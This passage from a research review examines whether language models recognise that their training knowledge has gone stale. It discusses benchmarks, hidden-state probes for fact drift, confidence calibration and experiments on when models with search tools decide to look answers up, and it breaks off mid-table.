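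Such errors are hard to notice because, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, a model unaware of a change falls back on familiar functions, and the resulting code often runs without an error message. The models also could not express doubt, because the code-completion prompt told them to output only the missing code. In one version of the test, Sonnet 4.6 could look up the documentation with a search tool, but it never used the tool in 16,444 attempts.

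### Why a model gives an outdated answer

Not every outdated answer is a failure to recognise that knowledge has gone out of date. A model can give an outdated answer even if its training data contained the new one, because older text on the subject was more plentiful. It can also guess, having learned neither answer. Its training knowledge has gone out of date only if the answer changed after the training cutoff.

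LibEvoBench offers the best evidence that the amount of training data matters. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have training cutoffs later than every library version in the test, so their errors cannot be due to changes after the cutoff. Their scores on changing functions still fell as the versions got newer, while those on stable functions stayed level. For Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 5.6 points in the oldest version to 11.5 in the newest.

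Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to the amount of code that programmers had written for each version by the time of training. They didn't count that code, so their explanation depends on ruling out the training cutoff as the cause. But the cutoff does seem to matter for older models. For those whose cutoff fell within the period tested, scores on changing functions dropped by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that identified the recency of training data as the main reason models suggest functions that a library's developers are phasing out.

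DyKnow's results probably mix the two causes as well. OpenELM 1.1B, a small model released in 2024, gave answers dating from 2006 to 2020 but clustered between 2012 and 2016. If it had learned from text from 2020, many of its outdated answers were already wrong before its training data ended. GPT-4's 13% is easier to explain by elapsed time. The version tested had an April 2023 cutoff, eight months before the check. At the rates used earlier for chief executives, 0.13 to 0.25 changes a year, 8% to 15% of facts would change in that time.

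Elbadry and colleagues separate the causes of outdated answers by looking up the right answer at the model's cutoff and today. If the right answers differ, the fact has changed since the cutoff. If they match and the model names someone who left before the cutoff, the researchers call its answer an anachronism. This required the full list of past holders for each of 1,342 facts. TempoMed-Bench could draw a similar distinction by reporting separate shares of outdated answers for guidelines from before and after each model's cutoff.

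### Predicting which answers will change

A model that can't observe a change might still recognise that an answer is the kind that changes. The simplest version of this task is to label a question as stable or changeable. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for it called EverGreenQA. The dataset has 4,757 questions, most of them from users of a chat assistant. Linguists labelled the questions, and a language model translated them from Russian into six other languages.

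Several language models did well when asked to label questions by whether their answers could change. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 on a weighted F1 measure, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. A small classifier trained on the dataset, EG-E5, scored 0.906. But when the models answered questions, their uncertainty correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether the answer could change.

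Models find it harder to make finer distinctions about how often an answer changes. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) asked six models to choose among twelve periods, from "within an hour" to "never". The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right period for 52% of questions and was within one step for 79%. Another language model produced the reference labels, which matched human judgement on 76% of a sample, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

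How quickly an answer goes out of date can depend on context. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" changes by the hour during the Games but not between them. Piryani and colleagues tested whether Gemma could tell how long answers to such questions would stay current, using two contexts with different correct periods for each question. With examples in the prompt, Gemma was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results had been independent, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time. The model may therefore have tended to give the same period in both contexts.

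### From typical durations to confidence

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) used predictions of how long facts last to correct a model's confidence in its answers. They trained a small language model on how long past facts in Wikidata had lasted. For each answer, this small model estimated the probability that the fact would last longer than the time since the answering model's training data ended. They then multiplied the answering model's original confidence by that probability, as in the constant-rate correction described earlier.

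One test used 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. A system that looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia was 37.9% accurate when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.1% accurate against the 2021 answers.

| How Zhang and Choi adjusted confidence | Average calibration error | AUROC for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Lowered by the same amount for every answer | 0.259 | 0.627 |
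| Multiplied by the predicted chance of lasting | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Set to zero for every answer that had changed | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The last row shows what perfect knowledge of the changes would achieve. Predicted durations gave about three quarters of that improvement in calibration but only a third of the improvement in AUROC. With 322 questions, the AUROC improvement could be due to chance. Most of the calibration improvement came from lowering confidence overall. For a second system, which answers from memory, predicted durations halved the calibration error and left AUROC unchanged.

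Pletenev and colleagues' test in the EverGreenQA study can't show whether EG-E5's ratings identify stale answers. They used the ratings to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly on six sets of questions. The ratings alone had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, equivalent to guessing. Konovalov and Khamadeev (2025) write in *Evergreeness of questions indicated LLM's self-knowledge* that the answer to a changeable question "may or may not be correct". But at most 18% of the questions in any of the six sets were changeable, and the marking used reference answers from when each set was made. For example, one reference answer gives Beijing as the next host of the Winter Olympics, so a model that answered "Beijing" would have been marked correct, although by 2025 the right answer was Milan.

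Zhang and Choi's test of GPT-4 comes closer to measuring flagging, because GPT-4 could decline in its own words. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79% of those whose answers had not. Its refusals were still a weak sign that an answer had changed, since about 53% of the questions it declined had changed answers, compared with 49% of all the questions. Even this small difference probably reflects the kind of question. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, so most of the changes happened before its cutoff and its answers to those questions need not have been out of date.

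Predicted durations also fail when a fact changes unusually early. Zhang and Choi give the example of a fact that normally changes once a decade but changes after only a year. Their system would keep its high confidence in the old answer. They also note that the system ignores how long the fact had already been true. A chief executive appointed a month before the cutoff gets the same estimate as one who had led a similar company for ten years. Including the start date would improve the estimate, but the estimate would still be the same whether or not the chief executive had left.

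## Evidence from inside the models

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it answers, might contain more information than its answer reveals, and more than an estimate of how long facts of a certain kind usually last. Researchers look for this extra information by training probes, the small classifiers described earlier, on the hidden states.

Early probes were trained to detect a simpler property, whether a fact is the kind that changes. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) collected 47,000 queries on 13 changeable relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, and 22 fixed ones, such as where someone was born. They trained each probe on some relations and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising which relations change. On LLaMA, an open model from 2023, the probe was 78% accurate at separating changeable facts from fixed facts with several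 right answers, such as a country's neighbours. A classifier given only the words of the question templates was 60% accurate.

### How the drift probe works

It is harder to tell which changeable facts have actually changed. Elbadry and colleagues approached this in five steps.

1. They used Wikidata to list everyone who had held a role, with dates, for 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. From these they made 3,511 queries that each name a year from 2010 to 2026, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?"
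2. They put the queries to six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The cutoffs they assumed ran from September 2022 for Llama-2 to June 2024 for Qwen-2.5 and two Gemma models.
3. They labelled a query as drifted if the answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata.
4. They recorded the hidden state at every layer as the model began its answer.
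5. They trained a probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. All queries about one fact went into the same part.

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training fits the weights to the labels, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

A probe can sometimes infer a query's label from the year alone, since events after a model's cutoff can't change who held a post in 2015. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the probes only on queries about years after each model's cutoff year. This lowered the AUROC from 0.94–0.98 to 0.80–0.93, depending on the model.

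The restriction may not have fully removed the shortcut, because the study defines the label in two ways. In the main text, a fact has drifted if the holder in April 2026 differs from the holder at the cutoff. In the appendix, the label depends on whether the holder took office after the cutoff, and "the holder" seems to mean the holder in the year the query names. Under the appendix's definition, queries about later years are more likely to count as drifted. With a September 2022 cutoff and 0.25 changes per role per year, about 6% of roles would have a new holder by the start of 2023 and 56% by the start of 2026. With equal numbers of queries for each year from 2023 to 2026, a detector that used only the year would have an AUROC of about 0.73.

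The study has no such detector for comparison, but removing temporal words from the prompts lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881. This suggests that the probe doesn't rely mainly on the year, although Elbadry and colleagues don't list the words they removed.

The probe also works on kinds of role it was not trained on. In an extended version with 18 kinds, probes trained on 17 had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the remaining one, compared with 0.88 when all 18 appeared in training.

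The labels describe the facts, though, not the models' answers. Across the six models, 850 wrong answers about drifted facts named a recorded former holder, and 2,139 matched nobody on record. In most cases, then, the probe was detecting that a fact had changed, and the model may never have learned the old answer.

### Why measures of confidence missed the changes

Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with methods that researchers had designed to detect errors or uncertainty.

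| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA | Correctness, as read from hidden states | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy probes | Uncertainty, as read from hidden states | 0.56 |
| Contrast-consistent search | A direction for truth, found without labels | 0.53 |
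| Drift probe | Whether the fact has changed | 0.87 |

The methods not trained on drift, including some simpler measures of output, averaged 0.49 to 0.56, close to guessing. One reason is that a model can repeat the same outdated name every time it answers, which makes its answers appear reliable in a consistency check.

Another reason is that these small models were usually wrong about unchanged facts too. Only 7% to 22% of all queries, depending on the model, produced a correct answer about a fact that had not drifted. The models were probably often uncertain about both changed and unchanged facts, which would make uncertainty a poor guide to drift. A model that knew most of the answers at its cutoff might instead be confident about both, and its confidence would also be a poor guide.

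Elbadry and colleagues also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty and compared their weights with the drift probe's. A probe's weights define a direction in a space with one dimension for each number in the hidden state. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ignoring signs, the 12 cosines between the drift probe and the others were all at most 0.09, with a median of 0.025. They conclude that models encode drift separately from correctness and uncertainty.

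Nearly perpendicular weights are weak evidence for this, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Llama-2's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions has an average absolute value of about 0.01. Two directions at a wide angle can also have the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports two directions in Qwen3-1.7B that are 81 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden state far enough along either one made the model begin its answer with words typical of a refusal.

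The probes' scores are better evidence. The correlation between drift and correctness scores ranged from −0.12 to −0.02, and the correlation between drift and uncertainty scores stayed within 0.20 of zero. When Elbadry and colleagues removed ten correctness directions from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.006. But this test isn't very sensitive, because removing ten directions for correctness or uncertainty changed the AUROC for the other by at most 0.020, even though the two clearly overlap.

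### Telling stale answers from invented ones

Among facts that had changed, a second probe distinguished outdated answers from invented ones with an average AUROC of 0.96 (range 0.89 to 0.99). If this result holds up, it could help developers choose a remedy.

However, the study's outdated answers name people who had already left their posts before the model's cutoff. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before September 2022. The test left out the stale answers that matter most, which name someone who held the post at the cutoff but has since left, as when Llama-2 gave Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor in 2024.

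The samples were also small. Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 of these outdated answers in the whole dataset, so a 20% test set would contain about four. The probe may also have detected something simpler than the origin of the answer, such as how famous the club was. Models may recall real former coaches of famous clubs and invent names for obscure ones, so a probe that detected only fame could still score well.

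The drift probe passed a more informative test, in which Elbadry and colleagues compared two groups of answers that all named someone who had left before the cutoff. The fact had changed again after the cutoff in one group but not in the other. On Llama-2, the probe's average score, in log-odds, was +4.1 for the changed facts and −5.7 for the unchanged ones. The other models differed in the same direction, so the probe was evidently not just reacting to old names.

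### What checking a fifth of the queries would catch

To see whether the probe would be useful, Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only 20% of its queries. They ranked the test queries by a score, looked up the top 20% in Wikidata and kept the model's answer for the rest.

| Basis for ranking | Share of stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
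| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The simulation supplied the right answer to every query it looked up, so a real system with imperfect search results would gain less.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. First-word entropy caught 45% of stale facts here, although token entropy was hardly better than guessing in the main comparison. The study also reports an overall accuracy of 71.7% from checking a random fifth of queries and 76.5% from checking those the probe chose. Yet the models seem to have answered at most 23% of all queries correctly on their own, so checking a random fifth should have given much lower accuracy. The simulation may have used a narrower set of queries or a different measure of accuracy.

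A second simulation, on four models, counted only errors in which the model named a real former holder, which are much closer to stale answers in the ordinary sense. Checking the 20% of queries with the highest drift scores caught 66% of these errors, compared with 34% for the best method not trained on drift.

### How a frozen model can carry such a signal

The two-worlds argument shows that a hidden state cannot depend on an event that left no trace in the training data or the prompt. But the state can contain information from old text that helps predict which facts will change.

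The simplest signal a detector could use is how often a fact of that kind usually changes. After three years, 91% of coaching posts have a new holder (at 0.8 changes a year) and 10% of companies have a new owner (at 0.035 changes a year). On an equal mix of the two, a detector that could only tell coaching posts from company ownership would have an AUROC of about 0.90.

Fixed terms can be even more informative. Pennsylvania does not let its governors serve three terms in a row, and Wolf's second term ended in January 2023. Text from before September 2022 was therefore enough to conclude that Wolf would not be governor in 2024, yet Llama-2 answered that he was. Companies and clubs also announce some departures and successors months in advance.

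Another possible source is training data from after the stated cutoff. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the model's pretraining data ends in September 2022, but some of its fine-tuning data runs to July 2023. The drift study uses the September date, so it may count some changes as unseen even though they appeared in the fine-tuning data. For Llama 3.1, the study's cutoff date may instead be too late, since Pęzik and colleagues put the likely cutoff two months earlier, at October 2023.

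Elbadry and colleagues tested how much errors in the stated cutoffs matter by training the probe only on facts whose label stayed the same if the cutoff moved by up to a year in either direction. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.840, down from 0.882, so training it doesn't require exact cutoff dates. But because the test labels still used the stated cutoffs, the result doesn't show how much of the probe's success came from changes the model had actually seen.

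### Comparison with past rates of change

Elbadry and colleagues built a baseline that uses no information from inside the model, to check whether the probe only detects how often a fact changes. The baseline divides the number of recorded changes before the cutoff by the years on record, then applies the constant-rate formula given earlier. A fact with no recorded changes gets a rate of zero, so the comparison covers only the 92% of queries about facts with at least one recorded change.

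| Role | Past rate of change | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All four ranked together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

The figures are AUROCs, averaged over the six models. The probe did better than the baseline on every role, so it does more than distinguish coaches from owners. The baseline cannot rank facts with no earlier change, but the probe had an AUROC of 0.777 on them.

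This shows that the hidden states contain more useful information than the past rate does, but not that they contain news of the changes, because the past rate is a weak baseline. It doesn't account for when the current holder took office, when the term ends or how often other roles of the same kind change hands. It is also a very rough estimate when the record is short. If a role changed hands once in four recorded years, the estimated rate is 0.25 a year, but that single change might have been unusual.

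The probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of labels that show what happened after the cutoff, which the baseline did not use. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels and given the role, the query year, the past rate, the holder's starting date and any known end of term. If that classifier also reached 0.905, the hidden states would add nothing to a good forecast from old records.

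Relying on those labels is also a problem in ordinary use, because nobody has labels for what has happened since the records were last updated. The training and test facts were different, but they came from the same period. Dozens of American states elected governors in November 2022, for instance. A probe trained on some of these states could learn that a governor near the end of a term in 2022 had probably been replaced by 2024, then apply this to the others. A more realistic test would train the probe on changes up to 2024 and test it on changes in 2025 and 2026. Elbadry and colleagues leave testing on future periods to later work.

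The probe also did better on facts whose holders appeared more often near a date or a word such as "former" or "until". The researchers counted these mentions in a large public collection of text, as a substitute for the models' own training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. This would be expected if the signal comes from past changes recorded in the training text.

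### Whether the probe reads the model or the question

A high probe score does not show that the language model has worked anything out, because hidden states preserve much of the question and the probe may be classifying the question itself.

Kazei measured this effect with 784 questions about well-known facts from before the cutoff, obscure facts from before the cutoff, and later events. For each task, Kazei trained one classifier on the hidden state just before the answer and others on features of the question alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden-state classifier separated questions about events before and after the cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model recognises its cutoff, because classifiers using only the question text reached 94% to 95%. They could do so because nearly every question about a later event named a year.

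The hidden state added more for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, beating the best classifier based on the question by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the difference was 2.2 points, which could be noise. For predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the gain was at most 3 points, again within the noise. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is the model's own action, so its hidden states must encode the choice at some point, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model need not represent. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to whether a fact has changed since training.

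Other work finds that probes for errors often duplicate simpler measures. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to an output-based detector raised its AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. In one of the paper's tasks, the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, and predicting the label from the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

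Confidence hardly predicts drift, so it can't explain the drift probe's success. The text of the question could explain much more of it. The small EG-E5 classifier described earlier shows that a question's text can reveal a good deal about whether its answer changes, but the drift study didn't include a classifier that used only this text.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe detects something specific to each model. For their main evidence, they took facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, so only the older model's knowledge of them was out of date. They gave both models identical prompts and scored each with its own probe. The older model got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases. They reason that fixed properties of the prompt cannot explain this difference, since both models received the same one.

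But the two probes were trained on different labels. A change in 2023 counted as drift in the older model's labels but not in the newer model's, so the probes could score the same question differently even if both read the hidden states of a single model. Training both probes on one model would be a useful control. If the gap remained, it would come from the labels, and if it disappeared, the case for a signal specific to each model would be much stronger.

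The comparison may also include facts on which the probes had trained. It covers 985 queries for Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, but a 20% test set drawn from Llama-2's 1,994 queries about years after its cutoff would contain only about 400. In the appendix on this comparison, Elbadry and colleagues examine whether the pairs of models are independent of each other, but they don't say that the facts were new to the probes. In other experiments, they rotated the held-out facts so that each fact was scored by a probe that had not trained on it, and they may have done the same here.

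The result is large enough to give some reason for doubt. On held-out facts, the probes for Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.83. If their scores were independent and followed bell curves of equal width around a shared threshold, Llama-2 would score higher on about 88% of the matched queries, but the reported figure is 99.2%. Strong correlation between the scores could explain the difference, as could testing the probes on the facts used to train them.

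### Whether readable information counts as knowledge

Suppose that better controls confirmed the drift probe's results. Researchers would still disagree about whether the model "knows" that its answer may be stale.

The argument for calling it knowledge is that a model can contain more information than it expresses. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. The hidden states evidently contained information that the language model's usual way of answering failed to extract. Wolf's case could be similar if Llama-2 had learned about the governor's term limit but did not apply it.

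A probe is a new model with its own training, so its predictions may draw on information that the hidden states don't contain. An insurer can estimate how long a patient will live by combining the patient's medical record with statistics about other patients, even though the record doesn't contain the patient's life expectancy. Similarly, hidden states may describe a role and its history, while the probe learns how such roles turned out from labels dated after the cutoff.

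Testing whether the model uses the information can help resolve this disagreement. Elbadry and colleagues did this with questions about heads of government. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states behind outdated answers and those behind correct answers about unchanged facts, then removed the direction of that difference while the model answered. This changed none of 300 outputs on Llama-2 and between 4% and 9% of outputs on three other models. Adding the direction had a clear effect. On Llama-2, it lowered the outdated name's raw score by 3.5, which cuts its odds against a name with an unchanged score by a factor of about 33. The researchers suggest that models compare competing names during retrieval and store the result without using it to answer.

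That conclusion doesn't extend to the drift probe, because the steering direction differs from the probe's, with an average cosine of only 0.06 between them. A direct test would push the hidden state along the probe's direction and record whether the model hedges, declines or names someone else.

Kazei did this for refusals on Qwen3-1.7B. On 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, a strong push along the refusal probe's direction made 97% to 100% of the answers open with refusal words. Only 30% were actual refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers. The direction clearly influences what the model does, but all 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about events after its cutoff, so they appear to depend on the date in the question and not on any sign that an old answer has gone out of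 date.

These models mostly did not know which facts had changed, if knowing means that their outputs vary appropriately with whether a fact has changed. Their confidence and consistency were almost unrelated to drift, and 31.7% of Llama-2's answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff were more confident than the typical correct answer. However, a trained probe could estimate the risk of drift from the models' hidden states. A developer with access to those states and recent labels could therefore use a probe to decide which answers to look up. None of the six models had more than 9 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether larger models use such information in their answers.

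## Experiments on when language models choose to search the web

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders, but anyone can observe whether a model with a search tool uses it before answering. A model that answers without searching has in effect treated its memory as sufficient. This evidence is limited because a model may search, or not, for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

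### What determines whether a model searches

Usually, the developer's software sends the model a description of the search tool with the user's message. The model then writes either an answer or a search request. If it writes a request, the software runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and lets the model continue. Whether the model searches therefore depends on its training and on any instructions in the prompt.

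A separate program can also affect whether a search happens. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The router's choice depends partly on whether the message seems to need tools, but the chosen model decides whether to search. A developer could also have a program trigger the search directly, for example when a drift probe gives a high score.

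In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how training and instructions affect when models search. They took the opening messages of 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally led to a search. They gave three OpenAI models the search instructions from leaked copies of one another's system prompts and counted how many messages led each model to search.

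| Instructions written for | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 407 | 478 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 145 | 417 | 640 |
| o4-mini | 169 | 440 | 634 |

Changing the instructions altered the number of messages on which o4-mini searched by up to 162. With the same instructions, o4-mini searched on 338 to 495 more messages than GPT-5.3-chat. Training therefore mattered more than instructions here. However, all three sets of instructions were general guidance, and a strict rule might have had a larger effect.

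### What developers tell models about dates and searching

Only some developers publish the instructions they give their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their frontier systems.

In its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and instructs it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. The software adds the current date to the prompt. If a user asks about a current officeholder, the model should give its latest information, say that it may be out of date and recommend a web search. If a user mentions an event from after May 2026, the model should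 neither confirm nor deny it without searching.

Anthropic also writes some individual facts into the prompt. The Opus 5 version describes the company's suspension of two other models in June 2026 and states that the notice is the model's only source for this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to get wrong. One example is a line in the Claude 4.6 prompt stating that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise answer that he was not. Anthropic dropped the line from the prompt for the next model version, whose cutoff was January 2026.

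These instructions give a model the two dates it needs to estimate how stale its answers are. They also make a chatbot's caveats harder to interpret, since the model may just be following the prompt when it adds "this may be out of date".

Anthropic's published system prompts contain little guidance on when to search. According to the company's *System prompts* page, these prompts apply to some chats with web search turned off, and Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. Willison (2026) questioned Claude Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, and the model replied that its search guidelines were in a separate, unpublished part of its prompt.

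A user-posted text, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, may show some of these instructions. It requires the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as who holds a role, and includes the line "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". If the text is genuine, the rule is sensible, because models are fairly good at recognising questions whose answers change, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular answer has changed. However, a model that searches because of this rule has recognised only the type of question, not that its own answer is out of date.

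Experimenters can avoid the chat apps' prompts by using the developers' APIs, but OpenAI's API adds the current date to requests. Willison (2025) also found this with GPT-5.

### Searches on news questions and general questions

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models through their APIs, each with its developer's own search tool. A language model wrote all 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were general questions with widely known answers, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half were news questions, each about a fact from an article published on 17 or 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "not enough information to answer".

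A model that recognises the limits of its training knowledge should search the web for the news questions and answer the general ones directly. Pathirage and Srijomkwan measured this with two scores, each an average that can range from −1 to 1.

- The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions. A question counts as +1 if the model searched and answered correctly. It counts as −1 if the model didn't search, unless it still answered correctly for a sound reason. Any other result counts as 0.
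- The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the general questions. A question counts as +1 if the model answered correctly from memory for a sound reason, −1 if it searched or abstained, and 0 otherwise.

GPT-5 mini, for example, scored +1 on 77% of the news questions and −1 on 5%, so its NAS was 0.72.

| Model | Searched, news questions with a time cue | Searched, news questions without one | Searched, general questions | NAS | KIS |
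|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

A separate language model strictly judged whether the reasons were sound. When sound reasons are not required, the KIS of all three models rises to between 0.97 and 0.99.

Mistral Small searched on 39 of the 191 news questions with valid results and got 38 of them right. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search. In those cases, it may have recognised that it lacked the information but still not searched for it.

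The results for the other two models are unreliable. The code recorded a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question, whether or not it searched. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently searched on 124 news questions but declined to answer 79 of them, perhaps because the search results never reached its final answer. For 31 of the 79, it gave a reason that mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. A model that allowed for the time that had passed since its training would have had no reason to call November 2025 fictional.

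### Why time cues weaken the case for self-knowledge

Time cues, meaning years from 2024 to 2029 or words such as "November", "recent" or "latest", appeared in 117 of the 200 news questions and 1 of the 200 general questions. A rule that searched whenever it found a time cue would therefore separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79, without using any information about what the model knows.

The models evidently responded to these time cues. GPT-5 mini's NAS was 0.83 on news questions with a cue and 0.58 on those without, and Grok's scores were 0.85 and 0.57. The prompt told Grok to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know, so its reliance on time cues may partly reflect that instruction. GPT-5 mini behaved similarly even though it was mistakenly not given the instruction, which suggests that training produced the habit.

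Both models still searched on about four-fifths of the news questions that had no time cue, and on almost none of the general questions, so time cues can't fully explain when they search. But the news questions ask about narrow details and the general ones about textbook knowledge, so the models could be reacting to obscurity rather than recency. It would help to test the same questions with and without their time cues, and to compare obscure questions about old events with obscure questions about new ones.

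A missed search wasn't always a mistake either. With search turned off, the models abstained on 43% to 77% of the news questions and on at most 0.5% of the general ones. When they answered a news question, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the answers must have been easy to infer.

Like most of the cutoff tests described earlier, these questions measure whether a model signals that it lacks information about new events, not whether it treats an old answer as possibly outdated.

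### Questions whose answers have changed

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tests whether models search the web when their memory may hold an old answer. Its revised version reports experiments from August 2026. One set has 288 questions in the form "Who is the current CEO of Company X?", chosen because the answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. A second set has 783 questions about fixed facts from before May 2024, such as who held a post in a given year. The prompts did not encourage searching.

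On the changed facts, GPT-5 mini searched 87.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 91.0%, GPT-5 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 93.9%. Each model answered 18 to 36 questions without searching, and every one of those answers was marked wrong. Some may have been refusals, which Kale's exact-match marking would also count as wrong.

These high search rates don't show that the models recognised which facts had changed. The questions contained cues such as "currently", and Haiku 4.5 also searched on 87% of the questions about fixed facts, only four percentage points below its rate on the other questions.

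Searching didn't reliably produce the new answer either. Overall accuracy on the changed facts was between 61% and 71%. Kale examined a sample of Haiku's failures after searching and attributed 48% to outdated, poor or insufficient sources and 39% to badly worded queries. A simple program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results reached 85% to 91%. Because that program also used a different search engine from the built-in tools, it's unclear how much of the gain came from always searching.

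### Weighing missed searches against needless ones

Kale asked the fixed-fact questions with and without the search tool, which makes it possible to work out the effect of each kind of mistake. With the tool turned off, Haiku 4.5 answered 41% of these questions correctly. The table groups the questions by whether the model answered correctly without the tool and whether it searched when the tool was available.

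| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 243 | 438 |
| Did not search | about 80 | about 22 |

The 243 searches in the first column were unnecessary, and Haiku should have searched on the 22 questions at the lower right but didn't. It searched on 95% of the questions where its memory was wrong and 75% of those where its memory was right, so it had some ability to tell which answers needed checking, but not much.

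Searching corrected a wrong answer in 295 of 438 cases (67%) and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 33 of 243 (14%). Those 243 needless searches cost about $2.40 in fees, at a cent each. If the same rates applied to the questions Haiku didn't search, the 22 missed searches would have corrected about 15 answers, but searching every time would also have made about 11 more right answers wrong. Haiku was therefore about as accurate as it would have been if it had always searched.

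These rates also show when a search is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the model's memory is wrong, a search improves accuracy on average when

0.67p > 0.14(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 17%. A chief executive who was correct at the cutoff reaches that risk after about 17 months, at the rate of 0.13 changes a year used earlier. A capital city practically never does. A good decision to search therefore requires only a rough estimate of risk, which a frozen model can make, and not knowledge of which executives have left. The threshold would be lower for a search tool that rarely spoiled right answers, and lower still where a stale answer could do serious harm.

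All four models also became more overconfident about the fixed facts when the search tool was available. The average calibration error of Haiku's stated confidence rose from 0.14 to 0.26.

### Different models, same messages

Models differ widely in how readily they search. Amani and colleagues sent their 1,000 messages to models from four companies and had another language model rate the factual accuracy of each reply from 1 to 5.

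| Model | Messages searched | Accuracy with search | Same messages, search disabled | Messages the model didn't search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
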